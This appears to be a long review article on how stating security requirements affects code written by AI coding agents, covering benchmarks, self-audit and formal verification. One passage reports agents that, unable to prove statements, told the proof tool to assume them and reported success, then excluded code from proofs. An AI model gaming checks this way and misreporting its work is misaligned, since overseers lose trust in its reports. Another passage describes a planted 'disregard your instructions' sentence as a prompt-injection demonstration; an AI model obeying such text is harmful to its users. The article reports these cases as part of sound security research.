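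The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) found that a one-sentence reminder had a similar effect on newer coding agents. The share of its 450 tasks with code that was both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share with working code, secure or not, barely changed. The code for most tasks remained insecure, and scores were especially low where a program had to withhold information or refuse to contact certain addresses.

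The benchmark's researchers suggest that the models still lack secure-coding knowledge. But the reminder didn't name any rules, so the models may have known the right protection without realising that the task needed it.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how mentioning security in the prompt affects code written for short programming tasks. Six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote safe code 21.8% of the time when the prompt didn't mention security and 84.3% of the time when it asked for secure code. The rate rose to 95.4% when another model first picked out the weaknesses relevant to the task and the prompt described them.

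In a separate test, four small open models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time when given descriptions of relevant weaknesses, compared with 44.2% when the weaknesses were chosen at random. With only the names of the relevant weaknesses, they still wrote safe code 88.0% of the time, so they mostly needed to know which risk applied and could then work out the protection themselves.

The low starting rate of 21.8% is not typical of ordinary requests, because some tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe method. A small model trained on the same dataset judged whether the code was safe. The gain was much smaller on BaxBench, which tests security by attacking the applications. Gemma 4 31B's share of working and secure applications rose from 33.8% to 42.2% when it was given descriptions of the relevant weaknesses, while its share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 62.0%.

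### Supplying requirements from a manual

Farinha tested a method that a development team could use without knowing the tests in advance. It draws on a general security manual, which Farinha had written and stored on a server that coding agents can query:

1. The agent sends the server the text of its task.
2. The server matches terms in the task to groups of requirements and keeps those that apply at the chosen risk level, which was medium for every task.
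3. The agent receives the list and writes the code.

The list contains no code or solutions. In one published example, each entry is just an identifier and a short name, such as "general validation of external input".

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote code for 59 Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark of short programming tasks with functional and security tests. It did so once with the security requirements and once without. GPT-4o, an older model, judged nearly all the test results.

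| | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed every security test | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Individual security tests passed | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Tasks that passed every functional test | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Individual functional tests passed | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Tasks that passed every test of both kinds | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

With the security requirements stated, 23 tasks went from failing to passing all their security tests, and three went from passing to failing. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Programs that had to keep user input from forging log entries passed none of nine tests without the requirements and all nine with them.

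The last row shows the main measure, which Farinha chose in advance. Eight tasks improved and two got worse, a difference too small to rule out chance (p = 0.109).

Two of the 23 security gains are doubtful because the judge passed code that never ran properly. Farinha had also used 33 of the 59 tasks in trial runs while revising the instructions, so the final instructions may suit these tasks better than new ones.

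The second experiment used BaxBench's 28 scenarios. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single response, using requirements that a separate agent had retrieved. In two other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked as a coding agent and queried the server itself.

| Run | Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | baseline | 26 | 17 | 65% |
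| | manual | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| | oracle reminder | 27 | 23 | 85% |
| Agent, first framework | baseline | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| | manual | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| | oracle reminder | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Agent, second framework | baseline | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| | manual | 19 | 16 | 84% |
| | oracle reminder | 18 | 15 | 83% |

The share of working applications that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of working and secure applications rose only from 17 to 18. The percentage rose mainly because fewer applications worked. If insecure applications stop working, the percentage rises even though no application has become more secure.

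A fairer comparison uses the 17 scenarios in which every attack finished, both when the model was given the security requirements and when it wasn't. In four of them, attacks broke the application written without the requirements but not the one written with them, and the reverse never happened. This suggests that stating the requirements improves security, but four cases are too few to establish that (p = 0.125).

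The combined score did not improve significantly in any of the three runs, but the experiment was too small to show that the manual had no effect. Farinha estimates that with 28 scenarios, the experiment had only a 14% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the one published for the oracle reminder.

On DualGauge and in each BaxBench run, a single model wrote all the code, with one attempt per task and condition. No outside expert has reviewed the manual, and the study didn't check whether the server selected the right requirements.

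### When stricter code fails a test

In the single-response run, the manual caused the model to lose six applications that had worked under the baseline. Two contained ordinary mistakes. One rejected every valid input, and the other relied on a library that was not installed. The other four applications refused something that the functional tests took for granted:

- an application secret of 11 characters
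- a password of five characters
- a login request with an extra field
- a request that did not state its content type.

Whether the code or the test is at fault depends on what the specification required. The test for the secret is hard to defend, because an internet standard that Farinha cites requires at least 256 bits and 11 ordinary characters provide at most 88 bits. The password test also falls short of the eight-character minimum in NIST's guidelines.

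The extra field is less clear. The interface description listed an email address and a password for logging in, but the test also sent the user's name. The supplied requirements included an instruction to reject unknown fields. However, OpenAPI, the format of the interface description, allows extra fields unless the description forbids them. The two parts of the specification therefore conflicted, and the code followed the stricter one.

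The same problem appeared on DualGauge, where 17 of the 23 newly secure tasks failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes the failures to four causes:

| Cause | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The code enforced a security requirement that the test did not expect | 7 |
| The test checked a detail that the task had not specified | 4 |
| The testing software did not run the code as intended | 4 |
| The code contained a mistake | 2 |

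A published source contradicted the test in only one of the seven conflicts in the first row. In the other six, the code followed a sensible practice that no standard defines precisely, so one could reasonably side with the test. Farinha assigned the causes alone and had a stake in the answer, having written the manual. Some of the 17 programs might also have failed functional tests even without the requirements, since most baseline programs did.

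Farinha reran the agents' BaxBench programs with longer passwords and secrets and with valid card numbers to see how much the test values mattered. With the original values, the agents using the manual had 16 working and secure applications in the first framework, against 17 for the baseline, and 17 against 19 in the second. With the new values, the counts were 20 against 17 in the first framework and 19 each in the second. Unrealistic test values therefore explain the deficit, but replacing them did not show a clear advantage for the manual. Farinha also chose the new values after seeing the original results.

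Security requirements can also lead a tool to add things nobody asked for. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 build 100 web applications each, with and without one paragraph of general security requirements. Including the paragraph cut scanner findings by 35% but doubled the number of outside packages the applications used directly.

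Some of those packages served no purpose. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose specifications did not involve user accounts. A package for logins or sessions was included in 36 of the 38 applications built with the paragraph and 17 of the 38 built without it.

With more packages, serious warnings about known vulnerabilities in them rose from 198 to 344, while serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed that any of these were exploitable. The paragraph also required that users act only on their own resources, but scanners are poor at checking such a rule, so the results are weak evidence of whether the tools followed it.

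### One booking service, three specifications

To test how much rules specific to one business add, Grynets and colleagues had a coding agent with GPT-5.3-Codex build the tennis court booking service under three conditions. In the first, the agent received only the user stories, technical specification and interface description. The second condition added the Application Security Verification Standard to these, and the third instead added a security model of the booking service. This model links each part of the system to its threats, the rules that address them and the tests that would check those rules.

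The agent built the service three times under each condition, and the researchers ran 221 hidden tests on every version. The most common number of failures was 50 without security requirements, 42 with the general standard and 36 with the application's own model. Repeated runs differed by at most two failures.

| Category | Tests | No security requirements | General standard | Application's own model |
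|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic | 43 | 17 | 15 | 9 |
| Match with the interface description | 34 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Input validation | 38 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Administrator safety | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Authorization | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strictness about data formats | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transport security | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Authentication | 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven other categories | 30 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
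| **Total** | **221** | **50** | **42** | **36** |

The application's own model helped most where the rules depended on the business. It nearly halved the business logic failures and eliminated the administrator safety failures, which the general standard left unchanged. The standard did better on authorization, but only by one test.

Fourteen of the remaining 36 failures concern whether the service's responses match the interface description, and these are not necessarily vulnerabilities. A program can fail such a test by correctly refusing a dangerous action but sending the refusal in the wrong format. Without this category, the totals are 37, 29 and 22, so the application's own model reduced failures by 41%, compared with 28% for the whole suite.

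Two more failures involve transport security, which depends partly on how someone deploys the service. The other 20 include nine in business logic and seven in input validation. Grynets and colleagues rate the types of problem they found from low to high severity, with a deactivated user logging in again rated high, but they don't report how many of each type remained.

We also cannot tell how many of the 20 are capability failures, because the researchers did not link each test to a rule in the security model. The security model may have lacked some of the rules being tested. In a separate experiment, an AI pipeline wrote a security model for a different system that fully covered only five of 11 known threats and partly covered the other six.

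The study covers one application and one AI model, and the researchers designed both the security model's structure and the benchmark. It supports the claim that adding application-specific rules to a general standard helps, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Asking the tool to check its own work

If a tool misses some of its requirements, a developer can ask it to go through the list again. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, tried this with five coding assistants: Google Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the free version of Cursor, Codex with GPT-5.3, and GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each assistant had to write a small web application with registration and login pages, using four kinds of prompt:

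1. **Basic:** a description of the application that did not mention security.
2. **Secure:** the same description, but asking for a "secure" system.
3. **Guidelines:** the secure prompt with a summary of NIST's guidelines for login systems.
4. **Self-audit:** a request to compare existing code with the guidelines, list what was complete, partial or missing, and then finish the job.

The researchers read the code and attacked the running applications. These are the numbers of assistants, out of five, whose programs had certain protections:

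| Protection | Basic | Secure | Guidelines | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands in the safe form | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Account lockout after repeated failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Logout after a period of inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Content Security Policy, which limits the scripts a page may run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The assistants wrote safe database commands without prompting. Most added limits on failed logins and inactive sessions once they had the guidelines, which included both. The guidelines did not mention a Content Security Policy, and three of the five assistants never added one, even when auditing their code.

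The evidence is too thin to support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that self-audit is "strictly required" for comprehensive security. The results cover only one program per assistant and prompt, and the audit also gave each assistant a second attempt, which might have helped by itself. Self-audit also did not always help. Cursor's audited program exposed internal details in its error messages, while its guidelines version did not.

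Xu and colleagues got weaker results from self-audit. When models looked for and repaired weaknesses in their own drafts, only 54.9% of the code was safe, compared with 91.2% when the prompt described the relevant weaknesses from the start. Self-audit probably worked better in the login study because the assistants had a written list to check against, while the models in Xu's study had to identify the problems themselves.

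### Specification failure or capability failure?

A failure that disappears once someone states the requirement was probably a specification failure. Four experiments allow a rough estimate of how common such failures are. In the last, the DNS experiment, Li and colleagues added a missing rule about capital letters to the specification.

| Experiment | Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
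| *BaxBench*, oracle reminder | working applications that attacks broke | 35% | 15% | 57% |
| Farinha, DualGauge | tasks that failed a security test | 33 | 13 | 61% |
| Grynets and colleagues, application's own model | failed tests, except those on the interface description | 37 | 22 | 41% |
| Li and colleagues, one DNS rule | successful attacks | 100% | 34% | 66% |

Stating the requirements removed about 40% to 65% of the failures. The figures measure different things, so averaging them would mean little, but together they suggest that specification failures make up around half of the gap in tests of this kind.

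Not all of the remaining failures are capability failures. Some occurred because the lists given to the tools omitted a requirement, as with slow text-matching patterns on one BaxBench task, and others came from faulty tests. The number of remaining failures is therefore closer to an upper limit on capability failures than a measurement of them.

There is some direct evidence that tools implement the requirements they take into account. Claude Opus 4.5 often cited a requirement's identifier in a code comment when it used Farinha's manual. For 15 requirements that each call for one specific protection, the protection was in the same file in 192 of 202 citations (95%). The check was a text search, so it shows that the protections were present but not that they worked. It also leaves out any requirement the model ignored.

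How much stating the requirements helps depends on the kind of rule. In the access-policy experiments, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote fully correct policies only about a third of the time, even though the prompt contained the whole rule. Except where the wording was unclear or the checks were faulty, the models failed because they weren't capable of implementing the rule correctly, and a longer description of it might not have prevented those failures.

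Existing projects also seem harder than new ones. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested agents on 186 tasks that involved adding features to real software. According to Andročec, only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem. Andročec suggests that a security instruction works best when the tool is still choosing an application's defaults. In an existing project, someone has already made those choices. The agents tested are now about a year old, so newer ones may respond better to hints.

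Some failures fit neither category. Deng and colleagues found that agents often recognised a security risk while working but did not implement the protection. Similarly, in *SecureVibe* (2026), passing the security tests correlated more strongly with writing a security control (0.47) than with planning one (0.29). An agent that notices a risk has inferred the requirement, and it may be able to write the check. Stating the requirement could still help by making the check part of the task, so an improvement doesn't prove that the agent was unaware of the requirement.

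## How should a security specification be written when a machine will implement it?

Stating security rules makes AI-written code safer, but researchers have rarely compared different ways of writing the same rule. Most published advice on wording and layout is based on argument rather than experiments.

Most of that advice comes from three sources. Grynets and colleagues wrote the security model for their tennis court service in a prescribed form. The AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, a discussion group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), has drafted guidelines for specifications that AI coding tools will read. *Agent Considerations* (Steele and Birkholz, 2025) proposes that internet standards include a section addressed to coding agents. Neither draft has official standing. No standards body has endorsed the community group's guidelines, and the IETF lists *Agent Considerations*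 as an individual submission that expired in May 2026.

| Recommendation | Main source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Name the actor, operation, resource, condition, exception and refusal | Grynets and colleagues | Tested only as part of a package |
| Place each rule beside the feature it governs | Grynets and colleagues | Unclear whether the package included it |
| Link each rule to a test | Grynets and colleagues | Tested only as part of a package |
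| Number each rule | W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group | Argued |
| Use one fixed term for each thing | Steele and Birkholz | Argued |
| Turn prohibitions into negative tests | Grynets and colleagues | Tested only as part of a package |
| Show examples of wrong code | W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group | Argued |

The application-specific security model reduced failures in the tennis court experiment, but it also added rules that the other versions of the specification lacked. The improvement may therefore come from the rules and not from the way they were written. A test of the format would give two tools the same rules in different forms.

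### Wording a single rule

The rule with which Grynets and colleagues replaced "The system must prevent unauthorized access" has six identifiable parts:

| Part | Content of the new rule |
|---|---|
| Actor | a regular user |
| Operation | reading, updating or deleting |
| Resource | any stored resource |
| Condition | another user owns it |
| Exception | an administrator role, or permission that someone has explicitly delegated |
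| Refusal | the operation must not happen |

The refusal is the least developed part of the rule, which doesn't specify how the program should respond when it refuses a request. A program that correctly refuses a request can still fail a test if it reports the refusal in the wrong format. The wording can also affect security. For example, the message "this is not your booking" confirms to a stranger that the booking exists.

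The community group similarly advises writing constraints instead of aspirations. For example, it replaces "Content should be perceivable by all users" with a rule that begins "Every <img> element MUST have an alt attribute", meaning that every image on a web page needs a text description. The example is about accessibility, but the same change helps with security rules because a program can check the constraint but not the aspiration.

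However, a constraint can cover less than the goal behind it. For example, a page could describe every image as "image" and still pass that check. The group therefore adds that the text must convey what the image is for, which takes judgement to assess. Where a rule needs judgement, the draft recommends saying so and describing the criteria as concretely as possible.

Precise wording also does not guarantee a correct result, since models often got access policies wrong even when given the full rule.

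Steele and Birkholz recommend using the same term in the prose, the data formats and the examples. If the prose describes a "credential identifier", the field should be called `credentialIdentifier`. If the booking service's prose said "owner", its database "customer" and its interface "user", the tool would have to guess whether these are the same person, and the ownership check depends on the answer.

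A fixed vocabulary can also build in a mistake, as when the music app's schema recorded "band member" as a general role.

### Placing, numbering and testing the rules

Grynets and colleagues advise putting each security rule where the agent will use it, such as in the description of an interface function, the data model or the acceptance criteria, rather than in a general appendix. The ownership rule would then appear in the description of the cancel function.

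Their experiment may not have tested this, because they describe the security model as an addition to the other documents. The study in which coding agents rarely opened a project's policy file offers some indirect support, because it suggests that agents may not read a rule in a separate file.

An invariant needs more care because it applies to every route. If the ownership rule appears only beside the cancel function on the web page, a tool may leave it out of the phone app. Stating the rule in the data model, which all routes share, would reduce this risk.

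Internet standards usually discuss security in a separate section, and Steele and Birkholz would add another section for agents. The new section would hold guidance on processing the document, such as how to turn a table of registered values into code, and they advise against repeating the requirements there. Their proposal therefore conflicts less with the advice of Grynets and colleagues than it seems to.

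Text addressed to agents is risky because an agent may obey instructions hidden in a document. Steele and Birkholz demonstrate this with a joke section, a single sentence telling the agent to disregard its instructions and draw a unicorn. They recommend screening drafts for such text before giving them to an agent. Steele wrote in a message in the IETF mail archive (2026) that they had used a lot of AI to produce their own draft and that this probably showed.

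For numbering, the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group proposes a small block of structured data for each requirement. The block contains an identifier, the strength of the requirement (such as MUST or SHOULD), the rule, a link to a test, a right and a wrong example, and the reason for the rule. Combined with the parts that Grynets and colleagues name, a block for the booking service could look like this:

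```
id:        BOOKING-CANCEL-02
level:     MUST NOT
rule:      A customer cancels a booking that another customer owns.
exception: An administrator may cancel any booking.
refusal:   Return "forbidden" in the standard error format.
           Leave the booking unchanged.
test:      cancel-booking-of-another-customer
reason:    Customers could otherwise take each other's courts.
```

Grynets and colleagues want each requirement to be traceable back to the threat that justifies it and forward to the code and the test. In their trial of AI-written security models, a reviewer could see which threat each requirement addressed, which asset it protected and which test would check it. They did not run those tests on a real program.

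Requirement identifiers also help people find the relevant code. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 cited requirements from Farinha's manual in its code comments, though this doesn't show that numbering the requirements made the model more likely to follow them.

Grynets and colleagues derive tests from the rules, including negative tests and tests of deliberate misuse, each with an expected refusal. For the block above, the test has Ben try to cancel Ana's booking. A second test should have an administrator cancel it, to check that the exception works.

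The community group also recommends negative *examples*, which show code that breaks the rule. It argues that AI tools have learned from a lot of faulty code and need to see which patterns to avoid. These examples could backfire, because coding agents often copied flaws from unsafe code elsewhere in a project. Nobody has tested whether a label such as "DO NOT" prevents them from copying an example in a specification.

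### Requiring tests before a standard is final

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now links rules to tests as a condition of changing its standard. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, anyone proposing a significant change writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). If the change affects behaviour that another program can observe, the proposal can't become final until three things are in place:

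1. The project's shared test collection includes a test scenario for the change.
2. A file lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, and either links it to a check or documents why it has none.
3. The reference implementation, a working example of the change, passes the scenario.

This rule was itself proposed in March 2026 as SEP-2484, and the Model Context Protocol index lists it as final. According to the proposal, developers turn the English text into code in many programming languages, and each translation can differ from the standard. A reference implementation doesn't prevent this because it shows only one valid interpretation. Tests written later have sometimes shown that two supposedly compliant libraries behaved differently.

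The rule makes omissions visible. If a proposal has ten MUSTs and excludes eight of them from testing, either the requirements are hard to test or the author stopped early. Writing the tests can also expose ambiguous wording while it is still easy to fix. If a test and the text disagree, the text prevails.

The testing rule is a weaker guarantee for security than it may appear. It doesn't apply to older changes, and it requires no security tests beyond those for the proposal's own requirements. Advice on hardening a program internally is exempt because outside tests can't observe whether the program follows it. A failed check for a SHOULD produces only a warning, so a server would not fail for lacking PKCE enforcement, which was a SHOULD and was missing from most of the tested MCP servers.

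SEP-2484 doesn't mention AI tools as a reason for the rule. But in the summary of a conference talk, Carleton, an MCP maintainer, lists faster code generation for new implementations among the benefits of conformance tests. The summary gives no measurements.

The OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, also tests specifications before finalising them. *OpenID4VP and OpenID4VCI conformance tests are complete and open for self-certification* describes a November 2025 test event for a high-security profile of two digital wallet standards. Pass rates were 98% for one standard, and 73% and 82% for two configurations of the other. The event was part of the final check before the profile's approval that December. The OpenID Foundation (2026) opened the finished conformance tests to developers in August so they could certify their own products. These measures apply to all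 implementers and were not a response to AI tools.

### Rules that the standard itself lacks

Linking every rule to a test doesn't help if the standard omits a rule. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, looked for such omissions in protocols that AI agents use to call tools, delegate tasks and work together. They compared each protocol with 11 principles of their own:

- Every agent has an identity that others can verify.
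- An agent's list of capabilities is cryptographically tied to that agent.
- An agent can't pass on more permissions than it has.
- Outside text can't change an agent's controlling instructions.
- Sensitive operations need the user's explicit consent.
- Every operation leaves an audit record.
- Errors and unclear situations lead to the most restrictive outcome.
- Credentials stop working when a session closes.
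- All messages have a defined format.
- The protocol covers every state of a session, including interruption and recovery.
- These protections still hold when someone connects two protocols.

Zheng and Zhang extracted each binding statement from the protocol documents, including 37 for MCP, and recorded its source, strength, who it applied to and whether it was ambiguous. They then built a formal model of each protocol and had a program search for sequences of events that broke a principle.

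Zheng and Zhang's classification of the results is useful to anyone writing a specification. If the standard contains a MUST and the code ignores it, the code is at fault. For example, MCP requires servers to sanitise the output of tools, but the reference library did not. If the standard uses only SHOULD, the problem is a weak requirement. If it has no rule at all, the gap is in the design. The Agent-to-Agent protocol set no limits on how far an agent could pass on a permission, so an AI coding tool could implement every sentence of it and still leave the gap open.

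The search found 33 violations of the principles across five protocols. Zheng and Zhang chose the principles, so the number is weak evidence of broken standards. Only two of the nine example properties they list are based on a MUST requirement. They have withheld some findings until developers can fix the problems, and their models are small, with two or three agents.

Specifications usually describe one system at a time. Suppose one protocol requires consent for a sensitive operation and another doesn't. A program that connects them could avoid the consent check by sending the operation through the second protocol. In five models of connected protocols, 20 of 21 security properties failed. These failures are unsurprising because neither protocol in a pair had rules for the connecting program. Still, they suggest that a specification should cover requests that arrive through other systems.

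### Gaps and errors discovered later

For decades, internet engineers followed the principle "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". Programs written this way often try to make sense of faulty messages. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that this hides mistakes. They wrote the document, RFC 9413, for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design.

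A mistake can become permanent when one program sends faulty messages and others accept them to keep the connection working, because new programs soon have to accept them too. For example, some web servers used to drop secure connections if the opening message ended with an empty field. So many servers had this fault that other programs had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering it. In practice, new programs had to work with the software already in use, even where it conflicted with the written standard.

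RFC 9413 has three main lessons for specification writers. A specification should define what a program does with faulty input. Where it doesn't, stopping with an error is often better than guessing, because people notice the error. Implementers who find a gap should report it so that the specification can be improved.

Thomson and Schinazi warn that security problems can result from "uncoordinated extrapolation of requirements to cover gaps in specification". They don't discuss AI tools, but an AI coding tool does this whenever it guesses an unwritten rule. Different tools may also make similar guesses, as the models that wrote DNS resolvers for Li and colleagues did.

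The advice assumes that people can update the software, which isn't true of every device. A server that answers every faulty message from strangers can also become a means of attack, so it may need to ignore some of them. According to a note in the IETF publication, the Board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice always applied.

### What a formal specification guarantees

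A formal specification states rules in a mathematical language, so a program can check them for all possible inputs instead of a few test cases. *Intent Formalization* (2026) places such specifications on a range. Ordinary tests are at one end and check a program as it runs. Logical contracts are further along, and a tool proves them before the program runs. Specialised languages are at the far end, and a tool can use them to generate code that is correct by construction.

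Solver checks on Cedar policies cover every request that a policy's schema can describe, but their guarantee is limited to the policy. If a phone app cancels bookings without calling the policy engine, the guarantee doesn't apply to those cancellations.

Amazon's cloud division has verified the Cedar engine with the proof language Lean, according to the blog clawdbytes (2026). Such a proof can show that the engine applies policies as the Cedar language defines them, but not that a company's policies express what the company wants.

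AI tools have made proofs about ordinary code much cheaper. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports on security software that coding agents wrote for the German company secunet, including encryption methods and secure connection protocols. The agents were GPT-5.5 in Codex and later Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. They worked in SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs:

1. The agent read a description or a published standard and wrote tests.
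2. It wrote contracts, which are formal statements of what each part of the program requires and guarantees.
3. It wrote the code.
4. A proof tool tried to show that the code satisfied the contracts, and the agent corrected whatever failed.

Philipp set the direction and reviewed the work but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for the agents' programs. The tool proved 49,280 statements, about a tenth of them for a component that a person had written. For one encryption method, the agents needed about six hours of supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than doing the work by hand, but the estimate is based on that single comparison.

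Most of the proofs showed only that the program would not fail in certain ways, such as reading outside a list. A few parts, including standard encryption and hash functions, had proofs that they computed the right result. No protocol had a proof of security, so "verified" meant much less for the connection software than a reader might assume.

Ten AI agents produced another verified program, a compression tool called lean-zip. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tested the program with 105 million generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code.

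It did find two flaws elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which had no formal specification and did not check whether the size declared in a file was plausible. The other was in the software that Lean programs need to run. The theorem about compression also covers only data that the program compressed itself, so it does not apply to damaged or hostile files.

### When the formal statement is wrong

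A formal specification matches its text if it allows exactly the same results. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) writes this condition as an equation:

**R(formal) = R(informal)**

Each R is the set of input-output pairs that its version of the specification accepts. The formal version must not accept a result that the text forbids or reject one that the text allows. A proof tool can't check this equation, because one side is ordinary language. It checks only whether the code matches the formal version. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a specification can be free of syntax and type errors and still express the wrong relation.

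Philipp found mistakes of this kind in the secunet software. An agent writing code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access, swapped two values in the calculation of encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had stated the correct order as a property to prove. The connection seemed to open, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, an established implementation. In another case, an encoding function worked only for the smallest of several key settings. Official test values for the larger settings revealed the error.

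The agents also weakened the proofs. When one agent couldn't prove some statements, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agents began to exclude sections of code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban exclusions entirely because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, can't be written in provable form. People therefore have to review what an agent leaves out of the proof as well as what it proves.

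Errors in formal specifications seem to be common. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites one study in which specifications accepted by a proof tool often had the wrong meaning. Some of AutoCedar's targets had the same fault. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification of an encryption method in libcrux, Cryspen's verified library. Symbolic Software and Cryspen are in a public dispute, so independent confirmation would help.

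One remedy is to test the specification before relying on it. According to *AfterVibe*, *Verus-SpecGym* found that running formal specifications on concrete cases caught errors that AI judges missed. For the booking service, a developer could check that the formal rule refuses Ben but allows Ana and an administrator, before proving that the code obeys it.

The proof tool can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus short proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have released a fix. For most projects, such bugs are a smaller worry than a wrong specification, because one fix to the tool protects everyone who updates it.

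### Objections

Detailed rules make a specification longer, which gives a tool more chances to miss one. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group recommends stating each requirement three times (in prose, as a constraint and through a counter-example), which would turn fifty rules into 150 statements. It argues that nobody can predict which form a model will use best.

The evidence on specification length is mixed. A much longer rules file had no detectable effect on one coding agent, and the tennis court service improved even though its specification grew. The group suggests dividing a specification into self-contained sections so that a tool can read only what it needs, but the tool may then fail to retrieve the right section. Requiring a threat for every rule, as Grynets and colleagues do, would also remove rules that serve no purpose.

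People have to read the specification too. In the minutes in W3C's *AI-generated software and Web standardization* (2026), one participant complained that web standards have become almost like code, with step-by-step algorithms that are hard to review and take up much of a working group's time. The participant wondered whether AI tools might allow standards to use simpler descriptions again. Another suggested writing in ordinary language first and having an agent propose a more precise version for people to review. The second idea keeps the precision, but reviewers would still have to compare the two versions. These were individual opinions at a discussion session, not W3C policy.

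Strict rules can also block legitimate use, as when Farinha's manual led a program to reject a login request with an extra field. This also happens with standards that people implement. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, originally required a router to reset its connection after an invalid update. According to Thomson and Schinazi, many developers ignored this rule and had their routers take milder action, such as dropping only the affected route. A later standard adopted that practice and set precise rules for different errors. An overly strict requirement may therefore lead to many unofficial versions, which is a reason to write down the exceptions and test permitted cases as well as forbidden ones.

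The hardest objection to answer is that writers can't list rules they don't know. AI tools can help with a first draft. The pipeline that Grynets and colleagues built to write security models at least partly identified every known threat, but they conclude that its output still needs expert review.

Refusing any request that the rules don't explicitly allow limits the damage from some omissions, but it doesn't help when a broader rule already allows the request. If a specification lets customers cancel bookings without limiting them to their own, Ben can cancel Ana's booking.
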